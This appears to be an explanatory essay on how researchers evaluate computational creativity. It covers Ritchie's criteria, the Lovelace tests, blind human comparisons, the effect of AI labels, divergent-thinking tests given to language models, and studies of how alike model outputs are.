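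The weights given to different criteria can decide which program is rated more creative. Suppose judges give one improvising program 8 out of 10 for interaction and 3 for competence, and give another 4 and 9. If interaction counts for 70 per cent and competence for 30, the first program wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by 7.5 to 4.5. A developer could choose the weights that suited her program, but the procedure at least requires her to publish the standards she used.

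The word counts measure what scholars have written about, which may not be what makes a work creative. "Program" and "agent" were among the top 20 words, probably because some of the papers were about computing. One of the 30 papers set out Ritchie's criteria, so the components are not entirely independent of that competing method.

In *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards* (2014), Jordanous used results for the improvising programs to compare her procedure with Ritchie's criteria, the tripod, FACE and a simple opinion survey. She showed the results, without naming the methods, to developers of such programs. Al Biles ranked her procedure first, the tripod second and Ritchie's criteria third. Bob Keller ranked Ritchie's criteria first, hers second and the tripod last. Two rankings aren't enough to show which method is best, especially when the inventor of one method ran the comparison, but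 both men put the opinion survey fourth out of five.

The survey's weakness was that people were unsure what to judge. Several asked for a definition of creativity before they felt able to answer. One said they were struggling to tell "like" from "think it's creative", and another admitted to rating the programs mainly by how much they liked them.

### The Lovelace tests

In 2001, Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the *Lovelace test* as an alternative to Turing's test, which they thought a program could pass by tricking its judges. Their test is based on Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything. A program passes if it produces some output through a process it can repeat, not by a hardware fault, and its designer can't explain how it produced the output. The designer may study the program and use everything he or she knows about it.

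A program passes the Lovelace Test only if its designer can't explain how it produced its output. Surprising the designer isn't enough, since Turing's machines surprised him but he could work out why afterwards. Kemal Ebcioğlu's CHORAL, which harmonizes chorales in the style of Bach, fails because he could trace each chord to his rules and the program's search. Harold Cohen's AARON, which makes drawings and paintings, fails because he could explain the position of an arm in the same way.

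Learned models make it hard to apply the last condition, that a program's developers can't explain how it produced its output. The developers of a language model can explain how it chooses each token, but they can't say in much detail why its weights led to one image in a sonnet rather than another. If the general explanation is enough to fail a program, probably no program can pass. If the test requires a detailed one, a language model may pass simply because it is complicated. A large network with random weights that produces repeatable nonsense may pass too, because the conditions don't require the output to be good.

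Mark Riedl's *Lovelace 2.0* test, published in 2014, dropped the original Lovelace Test's requirement that a program's designer be unable to explain how it produced its output. In the new version, a human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and a set of constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the request would be realistic for an average person. The program passes if the evaluator judges that the result is a genuine example of its type and meets the constraints. The evaluator can then make the next request harder, and Riedl suggested scoring a program by the average number of requests it passes across many evaluators.

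This version is much easier to run, but it tests whether a program can follow unusual instructions. A story can contain the boy, the aliens and the cat and still be dull. An evaluator can add "the plot must be original" as a constraint, but must then decide how to judge originality. Present-day chatbots can easily handle requests like Riedl's example.

### How often do researchers use these methods?

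Jordanous reports a survey from 2011 of 75 programs that their developers had presented as creative:

| What the developers evaluated | Programs |
|---|---|
| How creative the program was | 26 |
| Only the quality or accuracy of its work | 32 |
| What the project taught researchers | 1 |
| Nothing | 16 |

For three of the 32 programs, the developers said they were testing creativity but measured quality. One "creativity metric" for a program that harmonises music measured how closely its output resembled the existing music in its database, so an exact copy would presumably have scored very well. Only ten of the 18 papers that used or proposed methods for assessing creativity measured it.

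The survey is old, and more researchers evaluate their programs now. But Lamb, Brown and Clarke still found in *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (2018) that many projects lacked rigour, especially in evaluation. Kantosalo and colleagues (2022) wanted researchers to agree on how to report the basic elements of their programs. Ritchie's criteria have gone out of fashion. According to Jordanous (2022), critics objected that the criteria ignored how a program produces its work and required evaluators to agree on thresholds for each kind of work. Researchers have had some success using the criteria to compare story generators and music improvisers.

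In a workshop talk in June 2025, Max Peeperkorn, who had run one of the temperature experiments, said the field's evaluation frameworks were in trouble. One reason for concern is that most of them date from a time when a program had a few authors and a modest database. Ritchie's test for copying requires a list of the works that guided the program. For a language model, that list would cover an enormous amount of text, which its developers often don't publish. Tony Veale notes in another of the ICCC abstracts that generative AI may already satisfy a popular definition of computational creativity, although nobody built a theory of creativity into it.

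### Whose judgement?

Most of these procedures need judges, and judges can give strange results even when they use a method correctly. In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) asked non-experts to rate human poems using the leading methods for evaluating computer poetry. The non-experts preferred poems by novices to poems by professionals. High ratings from these judges would therefore be weak evidence that a program's poems were good.

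Researchers increasingly use language models as judges instead, since they are cheap and can read thousands of works. Another ICCC abstract, by Abdullah Al Rabeyah and colleagues, describes asking four models to rate unusual uses for everyday objects, a standard psychological test. The models largely agreed with one another and with the benchmark. But *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), which covers stories, research ideas and unconventional problems, found that minor changes to a model's instructions could change its judgment. Other automatic measures, including word predictability and overlap with text on the web, disagreed about which of two sets of texts was more creative.

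In *Seeing Differently*, Luthra (2026) deliberately varied the instructions given to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, asking it to score 1,069 European paintings from the point of view of three kinds of critic. The formalist looks at composition and colour, the social historian at the society behind the painting, and the iconographer at its symbols. In each role, the model scored every painting from 0 to 4 on the same 12 traits, divided among an inner, an outer, an imaginative and a moral "world".

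The simulated critics disagreed most about whether a painting engages with social issues. The social historian's scores for this trait averaged 2.60, the iconographer's 1.84 and the formalist's 1.35. They barely disagreed about whether a painting is rooted in a particular culture, with averages from 3.83 to 3.98. The painting they disagreed about most was Chardin's *Water Glass and Jug*, a still life. For engagement with social issues, the formalist gave it 0, the iconographer 1 and the social historian 3.

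Luthra concludes that creativity depends on the relationship between a work and the person interpreting it. The evidence for this is limited because one model played all three critics. The formalist's instructions were also to look at form instead of social context, so the scores were likely to differ. The traits include symbolism and moral themes, but they leave out much of what other researchers mean by creativity, such as how good a painting is and how much it differed from earlier ones.

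The study is better evidence about automatic judges than about human critics. A researcher who uses a language model to score a program's pictures has to give it instructions, and these can change the average score for a trait by more than one point on a five-point scale. Luthra suggests comparing the simulated critics with human ones, which would show whether real formalists and social historians disagree as much.

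## How do generated works fare with human judges?

Most people who come across a generated song or story know nothing about the program that made it, and many experiments also evaluate only the program's output. Researchers show people finished works, or collect answers to a short test, and compare the machine's results with those of human writers, musicians and painters.

### How researchers compare people and machines

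In a blind comparison, judges rate or sort works without knowing which ones a machine made. Researchers may ask them which work came from a machine or which work is better. These are separate questions, since a listener may recognise the machine's song at once and still like it more. Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) warn in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* that asking people to spot the machine can confuse imitation with quality, and that the results depend on which pieces and listeners the researchers choose. Asking which work is better is also a problem, because studies use different, overlapping criteria.

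Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) report in *Creativity in AI* that judges untrained in an art often disagree with one another, and that even when they agree, their verdicts tend not to match those of experts. Psychologists therefore use Teresa Amabile's *consensual assessment technique*, in which several experts in a field each rate how creative a work is and the researchers rely on their collective judgement. Nobody has to define creativity first, but the method works only as far as the experts agree.

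Researchers often report agreement as *kappa*, which is 0 if judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Two judges choosing at random between two stories would agree half the time. If two real judges agree three quarters of the time, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5.

Psychologists also test people rather than works. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. For a rope, someone might write "create a swing" or "wear it as a belt". Scorers count the sensible ideas and the categories they fall into, and judge how rare and detailed the ideas are. The test measures *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

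Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers often have a computer measure how far apart ideas are in meaning. A language model turns each word or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and "cat" were (1, 0), "dog" (0.96, 0.28) and "algebra" (0, 1). Cat and dog would be 0.04 apart, dog and algebra 0.72, and cat and algebra 1. The average of the three distances would be about 0.59.

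### Writing in somebody else's style

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared three language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Writers and models had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers without such training then judged pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine. The writers never judged their own excerpts, and the readers didn't know which was which.

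The researchers then repeated the test with models they had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, describe what happens in each one. For each author, they trained a version of GPT-4o to turn such descriptions back into passages. The training data excluded the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate.

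Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If readers choose the machine's excerpt 74 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds in favour of the human excerpt are about 0.35. Dividing one by the other gives about 8, although readers preferred the machine less than three times as often. Converting the ratios back gives these shares of comparisons won by the machine:

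| Readers and question | Model given instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict, partly because it removed features they disliked, such as clichés. A detector of machine-written text flagged 97 per cent of excerpts from the ordinary models but only 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned ones.

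In the second test, the human writers worked from 20 passages and whatever else they had read, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the result depends on 30 short passages. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (kappa 0.12), so their 70 per cent is an average over very different tastes. The trained writers agreed more closely (kappa 0.67), which makes their narrower preference more informative.

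The models and the human writers were also both imitating other authors, and the instructions supplied the events. Readers never compared a machine's version of Atwood with Atwood's own writing. The study is strong evidence that a model can learn a living author's style well enough to beat talented writers at copying it, for a median cost of $81 per author. It provides much less evidence about whether a model could invent a style or think of something worth writing about.

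General readers may prefer AI writing even without the fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. The readers chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample, but the result is close to the 57 per cent in the study.

A 2024 study had already found a similar result for poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and the first five that ChatGPT produced in that poet's style. People identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and took ChatGPT's poems for human work more often than the real ones. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for incoherence from a machine. Lamb,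 Brown and Clarke had found much the same bias when people wrote all the poems, with non-experts preferring novices' work to professionals'.

### Music

Deezer (2025), a French streaming service, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to play three clips to 9,000 adults in eight countries and ask whether each was entirely AI-generated. Two were, and the third, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), came from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy. Deezer announced that 97 per cent of people had failed the test.

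If passing meant getting all three clips right, the listeners in the Deezer test did worse than chance, since 87.5 per cent of people guessing by coin toss would fail. Something in the clips apparently misled them, perhaps because the generated songs matched their idea of a modern recording better than a 1970 album did. Three clips are too few to show whether other songs would have misled them in the same way. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it has built a tool for detecting AI music and presents itself as the only streaming service that labels it.

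Asking listeners which of two clips is better gives more useful information about the music. Rossignol and colleagues describe a study by Grötschla and others, who collected more than 15,000 such choices covering 6,000 clips from 12 music generators and used them to check automatic measures of quality. One widely used measure compares the overall statistics of generated clips with those of a reference collection. It matched listeners' preferences only with certain ways of turning sound into numbers, and it sometimes ranked a system very differently than listeners did.

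Rossignol and colleagues also propose a framework for musical creativity. It measures Boden's three criteria, value, novelty and surprise, separately and deliberately doesn't combine them into a single score. Novelty is a piece's distance from a reference collection, while surprise is how far the piece departs from what a listener would expect at that moment. A piece in a scale nobody has used might be very novel but so repetitive that every note is predictable. An ordinary blues that keeps landing on the wrong chord would be surprising but not very novel.

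Listeners may not distinguish novelty from surprise. In an experiment by Salamanca and colleagues, 43 people judged unfinished pieces made with a composing assistant. Their ratings of novelty and surprise were practically the same, and value and novelty were enough to predict how creative they found a piece. Rossignol and colleagues reply that novelty and surprise are hard to separate when listening to an unfinished piece, and that a computer may be able to separate them in a finished one. Rossignol and colleagues have not yet compared any of their measures with human judgements, so it's too early to know who is right.

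Streaming figures show what listeners do outside an experiment, though not very clearly. In November 2025 Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34 per cent of all new deliveries, but they accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of streams. Deezer also found that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. The low share may partly reflect Deezer's own policies, since it removes such tracks from its recommendations and leaves them out of its editors' playlists. Most new songs by human musicians also find few listeners.

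### Pictures

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed 50 pictures to about 11,000 people and asked which ones a machine had made. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Among people who said they loathed AI art, the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both machine-made. Alexander had avoided AI pictures with obvious giveaways, so people would probably have done better on a random sample. Image generators have improved since, though, which would make the test harder now.

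Elgammal and colleagues' Creative Adversarial Network had passed for a human artist mostly with abstract images, which don't reveal mistakes such as extra fingers. By 2024, machines could also pass with portraits and landscapes. But a person had picked the pictures that worked from the machines' output, so Alexander's test measures what a generator can do with a careful human editor. The editor's judgement is one of the abilities that researchers in computational creativity most want to give to the program.

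### The case against blind tests

Colton and Wiggins accept that it's a milestone when people can't tell a program's work from a person's, but they think the field relies too much on such tests. One complaint is that blind tests reward pastiche, since the safest way to pass for Bach is to write something typical of Bach. They say that only experts could reliably tell CHORAL's harmonisations from Bach's, often because the program's versions had too many of his quirks.

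This objection is strong against asking judges which work a machine made, since an unfamiliar piece would reveal that a machine made it. It is weaker against asking which work is better, because a judge could prefer something no person would have written. Chakrabarty and colleagues did ask which excerpt was better, but they had told everyone to imitate, so even that question favoured good imitation.

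Blind judges can't know how a work was made. Colton and Wiggins point out that the art world doesn't judge pictures this way, since dealers sell an artist's history, ideas and methods along with the canvas. In their imagined example, a dealer who agrees to a blind comparison impresses nobody if she picks out the computer's pictures and loses credibility if she fails. They also worry that comparing machines with people suggests researchers only want machines to match human creativity.

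Colton and Wiggins's alternative to blind tests is to present the work as a computer's, explain proudly how the program made it, and hope that people's prejudice fades as they see more of it. They also point to successes outside the laboratory. The Painting Fool has sold prints, a program called Ludi invented a board game that people have paid for, and the Continuator, a jazz program, has played with professional musicians. These are good signs that some people valued the results, but the buyers may partly have wanted a curiosity. Colton and Wiggins mention anecdotal evidence that people admire Ludi's games more because a computer invented them. Knowing where a work came from can therefore bias an audience for or against it, and a blind test prevents both.

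### Does a label change the verdict?

In 2023, Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings made by an AI system, each randomly labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". People liked the paintings labeled "human-created" more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, they must have caused the difference.

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 people rated poems by famous poets and by an AI for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Some were told that a person had written the poems, some that an AI had, and some were told nothing about the author. People who thought they were reading an AI's work gave lower ratings, whoever had really written it. Those told nothing tended to rate the AI's poems above the famous poets'.

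Both experiments used older systems, but that matters less here because the finding is about the audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they do not know whether labels would cancel out the preference for fine-tuned writing, since all of their readers judged blind. They add that a reader might buy a machine-written novel anyway if it cost much less.

People say they care whether music is AI-generated. In Deezer's survey, 80 per cent wanted clear labels on entirely AI-generated music, and 40 per cent of streaming users said they would skip it without listening. But 66 per cent of streaming users also said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. Some of them must have given both answers, so surveys may be a poor guide to what people play.

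Researchers usually call the effect of labels a bias. It clearly is one when people are judging how a poem sounds, but less clearly when they are judging whether somebody did something creative, because then it's relevant who made the poem and how. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the label's effect on liking and beauty depended on how much effort people thought had gone into a painting and how much of a story they saw in it. Colton's visitor preferred the dots that stood for friends to the random ones, without being mistaken about how the dots looked.

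### Psychological tests on machines

Language models can take the same creativity tests as people, most often the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible in all their meanings and uses. A computer usually scores the answer by averaging the distances between every pair of the first seven valid words and multiplying by 100. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* compared GPT-4 with human participants, who took about two minutes on average and scored about 77.

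Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person. GPT-4 at a high temperature averaged 85.6, better than 72 per cent of people. But the top half of people averaged higher than any model tested.

The comparison favors people, though the result is often taken to mean that the most creative people are still ahead. The researchers selected the half of the people who scored highest on this same test, then compared them with all of a model's answers, good and bad. The average of a top half usually falls near the 75th percentile, so a model could outscore nearly three quarters of people and still fall below that average.

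*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*), another large comparison, used the same task. According to a preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, models were no more creative than people on average, and people were ahead among the highest scores.

In other studies, machines scored higher than people, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictions to differences in method. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, a replication with the unusual-uses test, chatbots had higher average scores than people. Their best answers were also better when the researchers used an earlier study's instructions and time limit, but this lead was no longer significant when people received better instructions and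 more time.

It is also unclear whether a high score shows that a machine is creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that the unrelated-words test mainly measures novelty, and compares the models with a program that picks dictionary words at random and another designed to score highly. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, wrote a short program that builds its list by always choosing the word most distant in meaning. It scored 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

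The evidence that the test measures creativity in people is also fairly thin. Schapiro and colleagues trace it through the unusual-uses test. Scores on the two tests correlate at between 0.32 and 0.51, but unusual-uses scores correlate at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements that people report, which accounts for 4 per cent of the differences between people in those achievements.

Schapiro and colleagues then asked whether such tests predict what 55 language models can do. Models that scored high on the unrelated-words test also tended to do well on three benchmarks of creative writing, even after the researchers controlled for each model's general capability. But language models were the judges in two of the three benchmarks, so part of the agreement may reflect language models' own preferences. Scores on another test, in which people find the one word that links three others, mostly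 tracked general capability.

None of the tests predicted whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. GPT-5.4 scored highest for unrelated words, but it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of lists. A single list containing "quasar" looks inventive, and the repetition is visible only when the lists are compared.

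Some of the sameness in models' output comes from post-training. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97, apparently because the models kept repeating the same good answers. Making models larger doesn't help much either. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* found smaller and smaller gains across 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters.

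### Do the machines all write the same thing?

A judge who reads a single story can't tell whether a model's other stories are nearly identical to it. To look for such repetition, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on real requests to chatbots. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79 per cent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8.

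Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver. Using several models instead of one may therefore add little variety.

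Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated parts of the study with 15 models, most of them newer, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newer models' answers were no more varied. The average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8, and 80.5 per cent of the answers about time mentioned a river.

But Schaeffer and colleagues disputed what the numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Two answers to the same request will be more alike than that because they share a subject and a form. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72,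 and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the repetition is real, but a good part of the 0.8 similarity comes from answering the same request. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and that without human answers nobody can say whether the models use the image too often. They tried to collect human answers from paid participants online, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

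Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) made a more detailed comparison. The researchers counted how many answers in a human sample had a close match among a model's answers. If people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt" as uses for a rope, and the model suggests only lassoing cattle and making a swing, it covers three of the four. As a baseline, they also counted how many had a close match among answers from a second sample of people.

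The second group of people covered about 89 per cent of the first group's answers, whether the task was finding uses for a rope, naming unrelated words or writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Five open models covered 50 to 55 per cent at a temperature of 1, and only 21 to 40 per cent at 0.3. Adding the output of more models raised coverage by less each time. The models mostly missed the unusual human answers. In the fan fiction, they matched passages with familiar characters, places and dialogue well, but tended to miss fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

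Yang and colleagues' models were small by current standards, so their exact figures may not apply to the leading ones. The comparison was also between hundreds of people and one model answering hundreds of times. A novelist who had to start the same story repeatedly, with no memory of earlier attempts, might repeat herself a good deal. The result is weak evidence that a model is less creative than any particular person, but better evidence about what happens when millions of people get their ideas from the same few models.

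Users can get some variety from a model by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers covered a much wider range of meanings, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

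Working with a model can also make people's writing more alike. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had help from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it reduced the variety of the stories as a whole.
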